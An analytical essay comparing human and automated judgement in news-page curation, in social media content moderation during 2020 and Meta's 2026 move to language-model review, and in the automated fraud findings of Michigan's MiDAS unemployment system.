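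The editors' list did better on several measures of diversity, concentration and evenness. It also carried more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm's list had more "soft news" about celebrities and entertainment. This fits the German result in one respect, since Apple's algorithm worked with little or no personal data, as the German one did when a reader was new. But Bandy and Diakopoulos did not measure clicks, and the algorithm's list may well have received more of them.

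The two lists also had different purposes. The Trending section is meant to show what is popular, so celebrity news belongs there if it is popular. Editing did not guarantee variety either. A Columbia Journalism Review article about the audit mentions an earlier study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Apple's edited list in Britain directed attention to a few publishers.

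### Whether algorithms narrow the news

A study of the Norwegian tabloid VG found nearly the opposite. *Empowering Editors*, by Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, analysed VG's front page for June 2023, when editors placed some of the paywalled lifestyle, sport and celebrity articles and a personalised algorithm placed others. It measured exposure with the Gini index, which is 0 when every article gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few articles get nearly all of it. The editors' choices scored 0.83 and the algorithm's 0.46. The two selections covered about equally varied topics. The click rate was 2 per cent for the editors' choices and 3 per cent for the algorithm's, but these figures are so heavily rounded that the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

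Part of the difference in exposure arises because an editor who picks an article for the front page shows it to everybody, whereas a personalised algorithm can show each reader a different one. The study was also observational, and the algorithm could not pick articles the editors had already taken, so the editors may have had first choice of the popular ones.

On the German site, personalisation narrowed what individuals read. Claussen and colleagues measured this by squaring the share of a reader's clicks that went to each category and adding up the squares. A reader who splits their clicks equally between politics and sport scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one who reads only sport scores 1. For the fourth slot, the score was about 6 per cent higher under the algorithm, and it rose further as readers returned.

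These findings are compatible. Suppose an algorithm shows each of ten sports fans a different sports story and each of ten political readers a different political story. All twenty articles get the same exposure, yet each reader sees only one subject. This result would suit a newspaper that wants more of its articles read, but not one that wants sports fans to learn about the budget. The Apple audit didn't measure how evenly exposure was spread across articles or how many subjects each reader saw. It measured the variety of publishers on a list that was much the same for everyone.

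The amount of personalisation probably matters as well. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test at Aftenposten, another Norwegian paper, in which personal preferences determined only 20 per cent of an article's ranking score. Compared with the existing ranking, readers clicked more, scrolled less, spent longer on the articles they opened and read a wider range of articles. Three of the researchers work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten, but the test was properly controlled and suggests that a modest amount of personalisation need not narrow the range of articles people read.

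### The case for handing over the page

An editor can't make a separate page for each of 20 million visitors. beSpacific's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms*, a repost of the newspaper's own account, says that the Times publishes over 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page. If editors fill those places by hand, about four in five stories are missing from every reader's home page at any moment. A program can show a story only to the few thousand people it matters to, and can remove it from a reader's page once they have read it.

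A program is consistent as well, and a senior reporter can't get a story a better position by arguing for it. It is also cheap. Claussen and his coauthors estimated that automating the whole German home page would bring in about $18,270 a month in extra advertising, against $7,200 for a data scientist. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that every slot would gain as much as the fourth, which drew only about 3 per cent of the site's clicks. Still, the potential profit may explain why publishers are interested.

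Editors care about clicks too. The German editors watched their traffic figures closely, and the categories they favored for the home page were the ones that drew the most page views. Giving a slot to an algorithm there to some extent replaced a person's guess about what would get clicks with a better guess, rather than replacing pure news judgment with commerce.

Publishers have since gone further. *Trusting the Machine* (2026), an award entry published by the trade association INMA, describes how the Norwegian newspaper group Amedia gave algorithms control of front pages. It reports that dividing Amedia's lists of top stories by reader group raised the click rate of each teaser by 70 to 80 per cent. That is far above anything in the German experiment, but it is the company's own figure. A controlled test like Aftenposten's is a fairer comparison for the German results.

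The Times has kept more control. According to its account, published by the Nieman Foundation, editors rank stories by importance, and the program combines that ranking with its estimate of what readers will click on. Editors can also pin a story to the top, regardless of where the program would place it.

### What the algorithm is told to maximise

An algorithm can beat editors on the quantity it is given and do worse on one that nobody measured. Clicks are an imperfect guide even to commercial success. Holzleitner and colleagues, in reviewing earlier tests, describe the one that Liu and colleagues ran on Google News in 2010, with the method that the German site later used. Clicks on the recommended stories rose by 30 per cent, but clicks on the site as a whole did not, so the recommendations had apparently taken them from other parts of the page. (In the German experiment, readers with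 longer histories did click more on the other slots too.)

The same review covers work by Iizuka and colleagues on a popular Japanese news app. Low-quality articles often drew many clicks, but readers were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only articles that experts and a set of rules had classed as high quality, the ads beside them drew more clicks and sales. Higher quality can therefore bring higher revenue, but the company learned this only because it had measured quality separately.

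Designers can build an editorial value into a program if they can define it. Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, worked with a Dutch financial newspaper that wanted its recommendations to be "dynamic", which in practice meant more recent. They adjusted the program to favor newer articles, and according to Holzleitner and colleagues, readers got fresher and more varied recommendations that were no less relevant. A program can easily compute an article's age, but checking whether its central claim is true is usually harder.

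Once a program is running, it is easy to lose sight of the gap between what is important and what is popular. In 2024 the New Zealand Herald built a "Top News" model to fill part of its home page according to engagement and conversions (roughly, readers becoming subscribers). Neither measure distinguishes an important story from one that people like to click on. Yet the publisher's chief content officer says on the page of the Google News Initiative, which supported the project, that the system "understands what the most important news is at any time for our audiences".

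### Clicks, variety and truth

Suppose that out of every 1,000 readers, 40 would click on a true report about hospital waiting times and 60 on a false report that the hospital is closing. An algorithm that promotes the false report instead of the true one gets 50% more clicks. The site records this as an improvement because clicks don't measure accuracy, and the error goes unnoticed until somebody checks with the hospital.

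The German algorithm could pick only from articles that professional journalists had written and an editor had already put on the home page. It might promote a trivial story, but it could not promote a hoax from an unknown website, which Facebook's program did. The experiment compared two ways of ordering vetted articles, so a company can't use it to predict what will happen if it dismisses the people who do the vetting. VG's editors usually kept the first three rows of the front page for important current news and confined the algorithm to paywalled soft news.

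Variety of sources is no better as a test of truth. The three websites that carried the false story about Megyn Kelly would have counted as three sources and made a list look more diverse, while a list drawn entirely from one careful news agency would score poorly for variety. Apple's editors may have chosen more accurate stories than its algorithm, and their preference for policy over celebrities makes that easy to believe, but the audit didn't establish it, because nobody scored either set of choices for accuracy.

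Language models might narrow the gap, since they can read an article and judge more than its popularity. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) had several models score articles on editorial values such as analytical rigour, and compared each model's top five with a human panel's. It reports a 75 per cent overlap for the best models, which is presumably an average or an approximation, since two lists of five can't overlap by exactly that much. Another model, Mistral Large, chose only two of the panel's five. Newer models may agree with editors more often, but a panel that rates articles by reading them can also be fooled by a well-written falsehood.

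*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) uses a prompt that has a model judge how newsworthy an item is by its timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal, but not its truth. That is reasonable for a tool that helps journalists find leads, because a journalist will check each lead afterwards. If the same prompt were used to choose stories for a page that no journalist checks, it would favor hoaxes that are new, alarming and controversial.

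A third approach is to train models on editors' past decisions. Spangher, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Layouts in News Homepages Capture Human Preferences*, collected more than 3,000 news home pages, reasoning that a story's position shows how important the editors thought it was. An earlier version, *NewsHomepages* (2025), acknowledges that the models don't account for journalistic ethics or editorial mandates. The models also can't learn from stories that editors turned down. If an editor makes a phone call, finds that a story is false and drops it, the home page looks the same as if the story had never come in.

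## Content moderation when reviewers were sent home in 2020

There is better evidence of mistakes in content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules, than in the selection of news stories, because users can appeal and YouTube publishes how often they win. In mid-March 2020 the pandemic created something close to a natural experiment when Facebook, Google and Twitter sent their reviewers home at almost the same time and let software make more of the decisions. YouTube then removed a record number of videos, many of them harmless, while Instagram acted on only about a fifth as many posts about suicide and self-harm as in the previous quarter.

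NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* counted 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, nearly all employed by outside firms, and about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products. Software already did much of the sorting before the reviewers were sent home, so the effect of their absence depended on what they had contributed beyond the software.

### Classifiers, thresholds and reviewers

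A classifier is a program that scores a post for how likely it is to break a particular rule. Based on thresholds the company sets, software removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores, and sends uncertain cases to a person. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, from the Oversight Board, which Facebook appointed to review its removal decisions, describes the same three outcomes. Users can report posts that the classifier missed. They can also appeal a removal, and a person then normally looks at the post again.

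Much of the reviewers' work was rejecting false alarms. YouTube says that every quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Reviewers' decisions also help train the software. One decision can affect many posts, because Facebook's systems look for identical or near-identical copies of whatever a reviewer has removed. Suppose the software removes 20 copies of each post a reviewer removes. If reviewers are at home and don't make 1,000 of these removals, 21,000 posts stay up.

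An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Of one million videos, 2 per cent break the rules, which makes 20,000 bad videos and 980,000 harmless ones. A strict threshold, which demands a high score before the software acts, catches 70 per cent of the bad videos and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. A loose threshold catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent. (A strict threshold therefore makes a lenient filter, since fewer videos reach it.)

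| Invented example | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad videos flagged | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Bad videos missed | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless videos flagged | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| All videos flagged | 18,900 | 37,600 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 26% | 52% |

If the software removes everything it flags, loosening the threshold removes 4,000 more bad videos and 14,700 more harmless ones, or about 3.7 harmless videos for each extra bad one. The looser threshold therefore does less harm only if leaving up a bad video is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as removing a harmless one. This is plausible for a terrorist recruitment video, but much less so for a misleading shoe advert.

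A company with enough reviewers can largely avoid this choice. It can use the loose threshold and have people watch all 37,600 flagged videos before removing any. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the company would remove 18,000 bad videos and no harmless ones. At a minute per video, the review would take about 627 hours, or a week's work for 16 people. Without reviewers, the company has to either remove the flagged videos unseen or raise the threshold and leave more bad ones up.

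### YouTube casts a wider net

YouTube wrote in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let its software "cast a wider net", knowing that this would take down some videos that broke no rules. It said it did this because responsibility was its top priority. It accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

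The counts for the first two quarters of 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The counts for the third quarter of 2022 come from Google (2022), and the latest counts in the table come from Google's *Transparency Report* as it stood in March 2025. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

| YouTube videos | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 | One quarter, published by March 2025 |
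|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 | 482,000 |
| Reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 | 72,000 |
| Reinstated, as share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 11% | 15% |
| Reinstated, as share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Removals rose by a factor of 1.9 in the second quarter of 2020 (YouTube wrote in its own post that they more than doubled), and successful appeals rose fourfold. Creators appealed just under 3 per cent of removals in both the first and second quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. Tubefilter (2020) had earlier reported a success rate of 22 per cent for the last quarter of 2019, so the rate in the first quarter of 2020 was not unusually low. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube later corrected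 its count of reinstatements for the last quarter of 2019, so the 22 per cent figure may not be strictly comparable.

The true error rate is much harder to estimate. Reinstated videos amounted to 1.4 per cent of removals, but 97 per cent of removals were never appealed, and some of those were surely wrong too. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have removed more than five million harmless videos. That figure is probably far too high, because people who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal. The Financial Times, in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020), wrote only that "a significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules.

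YouTube also gave creators less reason to appeal. It normally issues a strike for a video that breaks its rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, one strike stops a channel from posting for a week, and three within 90 days close it. During the pandemic, YouTube stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but creators who lost only an old video might not have bothered to appeal, so the appeal figures may understate the increase in mistakes.

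Broader automated removal also had benefits. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44 per cent of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter had no views, and over 70 per cent had fewer than ten. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, offered this as proof of the power of AI. Speed matters with violent videos because viewers can copy them. But these percentages cover everything YouTube removed, including the harmless videos, so they show how fast the software acted but don't measure its accuracy.

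In September 2020 Mohan told the Financial Times that YouTube was bringing back more reviewers, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. He said the company had chosen to err on the side of removal while it relied on machines that were less precise than people. Appeals succeeded much less often in the later quarters. The reviewers' return may explain part of that drop, but the software also had years to improve. Creators were also appealing a larger share of removals by then, about 5 per cent, and the extra appeals may have been weaker.

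### Facebook and Instagram lose reviewers for the worst material

The number of posts that Facebook and Instagram acted on rose in some categories and fell in others. The figures below come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020). Rosen was the Facebook vice president in charge of the work.

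| Posts acted on | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
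| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | +308% |

Rosen attributed the falls in enforcement against self-harm content on both services and child exploitation content on Instagram to the shortage of reviewers. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), he says that reviewers could not look at very graphic material at home around their families, so the company had begun to bring a small number back into offices. Facebook also used software to rank posts by severity so that the remaining reviewers saw the worst first. If the ranking worked, the posts that the company missed were on average less dangerous than those it caught, and harm grew less than the number of missed posts did.

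Instagram provides the clearest evidence that the reviewers mattered. Between July and September, as more of them returned, actions on self-harm content rose back to 1.3 million and actions on child exploitation content to 1.0 million, both close to their levels at the start of the year, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). A change in what people posted could also explain the fall and recovery, but it would have had to coincide with the reviewers' absence in both categories.

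The evidence from Facebook's main site is weaker. Gizmodo notes that the company acted on 5 million self-harm posts in the last quarter of 2019. The biggest drop, to 1.7 million, came in the next quarter, which was nearly over when the reviewers left. Even if Facebook had stopped all its work on self-harm for the last two of that quarter's 13 weeks, the total would have dropped by only about 15 per cent. Something else must have caused most of that drop, and it may still have been lowering the numbers in the spring.

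Child safety enforcement collapsed on Instagram during this period, but it rose slightly on Facebook, and YouTube's removals in that area more than tripled. Accounts of the period often mention only a collapse. Since the trends differed across platforms, the subject alone can't explain them. A likelier explanation is how each system handled suspicious posts that no one had time to review. YouTube had decided to take such videos down, while Instagram probably left more of them up until a person could decide. Whether a system waited for approval or acted unless someone objected affected many more posts than usual because the reviewers were at home.

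### Why the rise in hate-speech removals is harder to read

Facebook's removals of hate speech more than doubled in the quarter when its reviewers were away, probably mainly because the company had expanded its automatic detection, rather than because the unsupervised software had become overzealous. At the start of the year, Facebook expanded detection in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English. In the spring, it added more automation in English, Spanish and Burmese. When reporters on the press call asked whether anything else explained the increase, Rosen said it was largely the technology.

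Later figures support him. Facebook's hate-speech removals rose from 25.2 million in the first quarter of 2021 to 31.5 million in the second, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Reports Content Improvement, Concedes 'There Is No Perfect Here'*. If the absence of reviewers had caused the jump in 2020, removals should have fallen once the reviewers returned.

People may also have posted more hate speech. A French journalist on the call pointed out that everyone was at home and online, and that French campaigners had reported an increase. Rosen replied that Facebook wanted to measure prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a rule, but didn't yet have a figure for hate speech. Prevalence helps separate the possible causes, because if removals double and prevalence falls, the software is probably catching more, whereas if both rise, people are probably posting more. Facebook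 normally measured prevalence for violent content and adult nudity, but it suspended that work that quarter to concentrate on removals, so the figures are missing from the period when they would have been most useful.

Facebook's appeal figures can't fill the gap because the company often couldn't offer appeals, whereas YouTube put extra staff on them. Gizmodo describes Facebook's numbers as close to zero in every category. Users could still click to say that they disagreed, and Facebook's teams reviewed those responses in bulk. They restored some posts without a formal appeal, including 533,000 removed as terrorism, about 6 per cent of the quarter's terrorism removals, and 135,000 removed as organised hate. These figures show that the software made many mistakes, but not what share of them Facebook found.

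Facebook could not tell reporters how many reviewers it had lost. Rosen said in August that most were working again from home, though not on everything they had handled before. The second-quarter figures therefore cover some weeks with few reviewers and others with many. Facebook also removed over 7 million pieces of harmful misinformation about Covid-19 that quarter, a job that hadn't existed a year before. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company later revised some of its 2020 figures, including those for self-harm. A fall of 79 per cent is too large for these complications to explain, but a fall of 15 per cent, such as the one in Facebook's actions against organised hate, might mean very little.

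### Who bore the errors

*What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020) describes people affected by both too much removal and too little. Syrian activists and journalists use social media to document possible war crimes, and their footage of an atrocity can look much like a terrorist group's. Scores of activists lost their accounts overnight, often with no right to appeal. French groups that campaign against racism and anti-Semitism counted over 40 per cent more hate speech on Twitter, which removed less than 12 per cent of it. The groups did not say what share Twitter had removed before, so their figures are better evidence that hate speech increased than that moderation got worse.

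Australia's online safety regulator reported a much larger increase. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told Axios (*Facebook's content-review black hole*, 2023) that her agency saw 600 per cent more illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic. She said Facebook had admitted at the time that its AI was still very imperfect and that it needed people. Her figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from weaker moderation and how much from heavier use. The EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the reviewers left just as social media use and misinformation surged.

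A wrongful removal usually has an identifiable victim who can complain, as the Syrian activists did. A post about self-harm that stays up may hurt a teenager who never reports it and doesn't know that a reviewer would have taken it down. A company that judges its software mainly by complaints will tend to notice the harmless posts it removed and overlook the harmful ones it missed.

### Meta raises its thresholds

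Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed direction in January 2025. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that the company would limit its automatic filters to severe violations and require much higher confidence before they removed anything. This corresponds to moving from the loose threshold to the strict one in the invented example. It should mean fewer wrongful removals and more bad posts left up, even if the software and the reviewers are as good as before.

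The change also makes later statistics harder to interpret. If Meta removes fewer posts and restores fewer after appeals, its classifiers may have improved, or it may be attempting less moderation. Similarly, successful appeals at YouTube rose in the second quarter of 2020 both because the company lost reviewers and because it decided to loosen its thresholds, and the published figures can't separate the two effects.

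### Language models take over from reviewers

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models and would cut back on outside firms that supply reviewers, such as Accenture. Meta said, as quoted by Social Media Today, that it would deploy the systems only after they had consistently done better than its current methods. It also said that people would still play an important part in high-risk decisions.

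By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta aimed to raise the share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents this target as a cut in staff, which is a different and larger claim.

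There are good reasons to expect language models to moderate content better than the software of 2020 did. Older classifiers struggled with satire and fast-changing slang, whereas a language model can take in more of a post's context and works in many more languages. It can also screen graphic material that can traumatise human reviewers. Reviewers in 2020 had very little support for that work, and one told Scott and Kayali that the months away from it were a relief.

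Meta says that in tests since March 2026 the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more real violations. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, which summarises the same report, describes the tests as preliminary. Both figures are relative to human performance, so the models' error rate cannot be calculated without knowing the reviewers' error rate.

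A model could find 10 per cent more violations and make 13 per cent fewer errors, as Meta claims, and still wrongly remove more posts than human reviewers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 posts in a batch break the rules, and that reviewers catch 160 of them, miss 40 and wrongly remove 60 harmless posts, for 100 errors in all. A model that finds 10 per cent more violations catches 176 and misses 24. If it makes 13 per cent fewer errors, its total is 87, of which 63 are wrongful removals, three more than the reviewers made. Meta's claim could therefore be true alongside the complaint of a company insider, who told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

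Meta's claims for single categories are stronger. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and Vanguard adds that they made 60 per cent fewer errors. These are also the company's own results. A gain that large in one category suggests that results vary widely around the 13 per cent average, and the models may do worse than people in some areas. In 2020 the figures for hate speech and self-harm moved in opposite directions, and an average of the two would have hidden the problem on Instagram.

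Meta has also changed its account of which work needs people. In 2020 Rosen said the loss of reviewers had hurt moderation of graphic content most, and he told reporters that people had to keep tuning the software because offenders keep changing how they express themselves. In the 2026 announcement, as quoted by RTÉ, the work "better-suited to technology" includes repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. Better models could justify the reversal, but a model trained on past decisions may not recognise a new scam until somebody has identified it.

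The Decoder reports that Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. If the models do 90 per cent of the reviews in a category, people make about 90 per cent fewer new decisions there, which leaves less material for teaching the models new slang and checking whether they have drifted. Meta could address this by having people review a random sample of posts, including posts that the models left alone. Appeals, which people at Meta usually still handle, can't replace this sample, because nobody appeals against a harmful post that the models left up.

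## Automated fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment system

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency took the unusual step of reviewing automated decisions that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people guilty of benefit fraud. By August 2017, its staff had rechecked 62,784 of those findings and reversed about 70 per cent. They kept separate counts for the cases that the computer had decided and those that had gone to an investigator.

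### From a mismatch to a debt

Five former claimants sued over the system in federal court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* gives the fullest account of how it worked. Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, while employers reported wages every quarter. MiDAS compared the two and flagged anyone who had both wages and benefits in the same quarter. This overlap justified an inquiry but was not evidence of fraud, since a person can work for ten weeks of a quarter and be unemployed for the other three.

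The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. When an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, which the court calls "income-spreading". Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for ten weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other three. Her wages come to $6,500, so MiDAS assigns $500 in wages to every week, including the three for which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

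One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, offered her file as proof that the agency had used the formula, because it showed wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Other mismatches arose without the formula. In December 2025 Northern Express described a part-time worker, Martin, who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she earned in each week, and MiDAS found fraud because the figures differed. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

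After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen paperless contact received a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. The others got a letter at their last known address. Because MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, many of these people had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency didn't update its records, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same addresses.

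People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they didn't reply, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Those who replied had to say whether they had intentionally given false information, then choose from a list of reasons why they believed they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS recorded fraud for anyone who chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim for them, even if they had denied any intent. Michigan law requires an intentional misrepresentation for fraud, but MiDAS had no means of judging intent.

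A finding of fraud added a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was under $500, and usually four times if it was more, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt, with interest at 1 per cent a month. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Appealing on time did not always prevent this. Grant Bauserman, whose case appears in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), promptly protested a demand for $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its finding void in September and returned the money.

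### What the review found

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016 that 93 per cent of the fraud findings checked by then were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact numbers for that first stage of the review. The agency published later numbers in two notices, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

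| Group | Published | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first stage | December 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement, interim | May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Decided by computer, final | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The most quoted comparison, 93 per cent against 44 per cent, uses a first-stage figure for the computer group and a final figure for the other group. The final figures are 85 per cent and 44 per cent. If the final computer group includes the 22,427 cases from the first stage, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining cases in that group.

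A reversal did not show that the person had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the agency had relied on quarterly wages and later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed for. Reviewers also threw out findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. Some people who had cheated therefore probably escaped. Still, the state has no grounds to fine someone for hiding work in a given week if it can't show that they worked that week.

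The review also gives some evidence on how many uncontested decisions are wrong, which YouTube's appeal figures could not show. In Michigan, appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent of the total, and most of the findings that nobody appealed were wrong. YouTube's unappealed removals may have been wrong much less often, because a creator usually knows that a video has been removed, whereas many people in Michigan first heard of the accusation when the state took their money.

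### Did the investigators halve the error rate?

The agency did not assign cases at random, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure what the investigators contributed. Cases that went to an investigator may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with. They may also have included fewer people who had never replied, and the reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond, whoever had made it.

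An invented example shows how much missing replies could explain. Suppose reviewers reverse all the findings against people who didn't reply and a quarter of the rest. If 80 per cent of the computer's cases involved no reply, its reversal rate is 80 + 5, or 85 per cent. If 25 per cent of the investigators' cases involved no reply, their reversal rate is 25 + 19, or 44 per cent. These rates match the agency's actual ones, even though the investigators' judgement made no difference in the example.

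The investigators could still have helped by telephoning claimants, as reviewers eventually did. In the May 2017 figures, 15 per cent of reversals happened because the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

But nearly half of the findings with human involvement were also wrong, and the agency's rules explain much of that. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the district court notes that staff could make a fraud finding themselves but used the same decision trees as the software. Those trees required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to reply, so an examiner who followed them carefully would make the same mistake as the software.

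Another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, had her case decided almost entirely by people. A staff member opened it, and MiDAS posted the questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. Weeks later she phoned the agency and gave a homeless shelter as her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. An examiner, with a manager's approval, found her guilty of fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

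It is unclear which cases had human involvement. MiDAS marked each step it took with the word "batch". In the case of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, a "batch" step closed the file about four hours after an employee opened it, but a different employee swore that she had decided the case. The agency once estimated that only 14.8 per cent of fraud findings, or about 10,000, were potentially automatic, but its final count of cases resolved by the computer was 40,195.

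### One rule and thousands of findings

No comparable review covers the years before MiDAS, so there is no way to tell whether automation raised the share of fraud findings that were wrong. It did change the pattern of errors, because one faulty rule produced the same mistake in every matching case. A single faulty inference from averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the May 2017 figures, or nearly 5,000 findings. Staff had taken some part in these cases, but their involvement had not prevented the errors.

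MiDAS's rules also shifted the burden of proof from the agency, which should have had to show that a claimant lied, to claimants, who had to show that they hadn't. Many of them had never seen the accusation. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid a claimant, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. In many cases, there was no official who had read the file and could explain the accusation.

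The software was simple, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed decision trees and did not score the likelihood of fraud as a content classifier scores a post, so there was no threshold to adjust. Its mistakes came from instructions that officials had chosen. FAST Enterprises, a software company, wrote the code, but an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the decision trees.

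The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. CSG wanted to change that culture. Staff who hesitated no doubt let some real fraud pass, but they also spared some honest people, and automation removed that restraint. CSG had proposed keeping examiners to review decisions suggested by the system. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so it would have been easier to agree.

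These errors did not come mainly from automation complacency. Where the computer decided alone, there was no human reviewer to become complacent, and where staff applied the trees, their instructions prevented them from checking properly. Some examiners may also have been careless, but the reversal rates can't show how many.

### The agency's defence

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who directed the agency from April 2014, testified that she was unaware of any problems with MiDAS and that "it did what we thought it was to do". That is largely true of the software itself. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's head of policy, Stephen Geskey, said he had advised against the decision trees for fraud but his superiors ignored him. The court could not establish whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

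In July 2015 a claimants' advocate named Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that he was seeing case after case of honest people charged with what he called "robo-fraud". Claimants had already sued state officials in April. The automatic findings had run for 22 months when Moffett-Massey had them switched off in August, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

The agency kept defending the practice after ending it. In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. The department's formal report in November concluded that the agency had broken federal law, partly by finding intent to deceive without having a staff member assess that intent.

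The agency also pointed out that claimants were responsible for keeping their addresses current and reading their messages. This point has some merit. Someone had opened lead plaintiff Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding against her, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. But the agency fined people for lying about their wages, and failing to read a message is not evidence that someone lied.

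### Human decisions return

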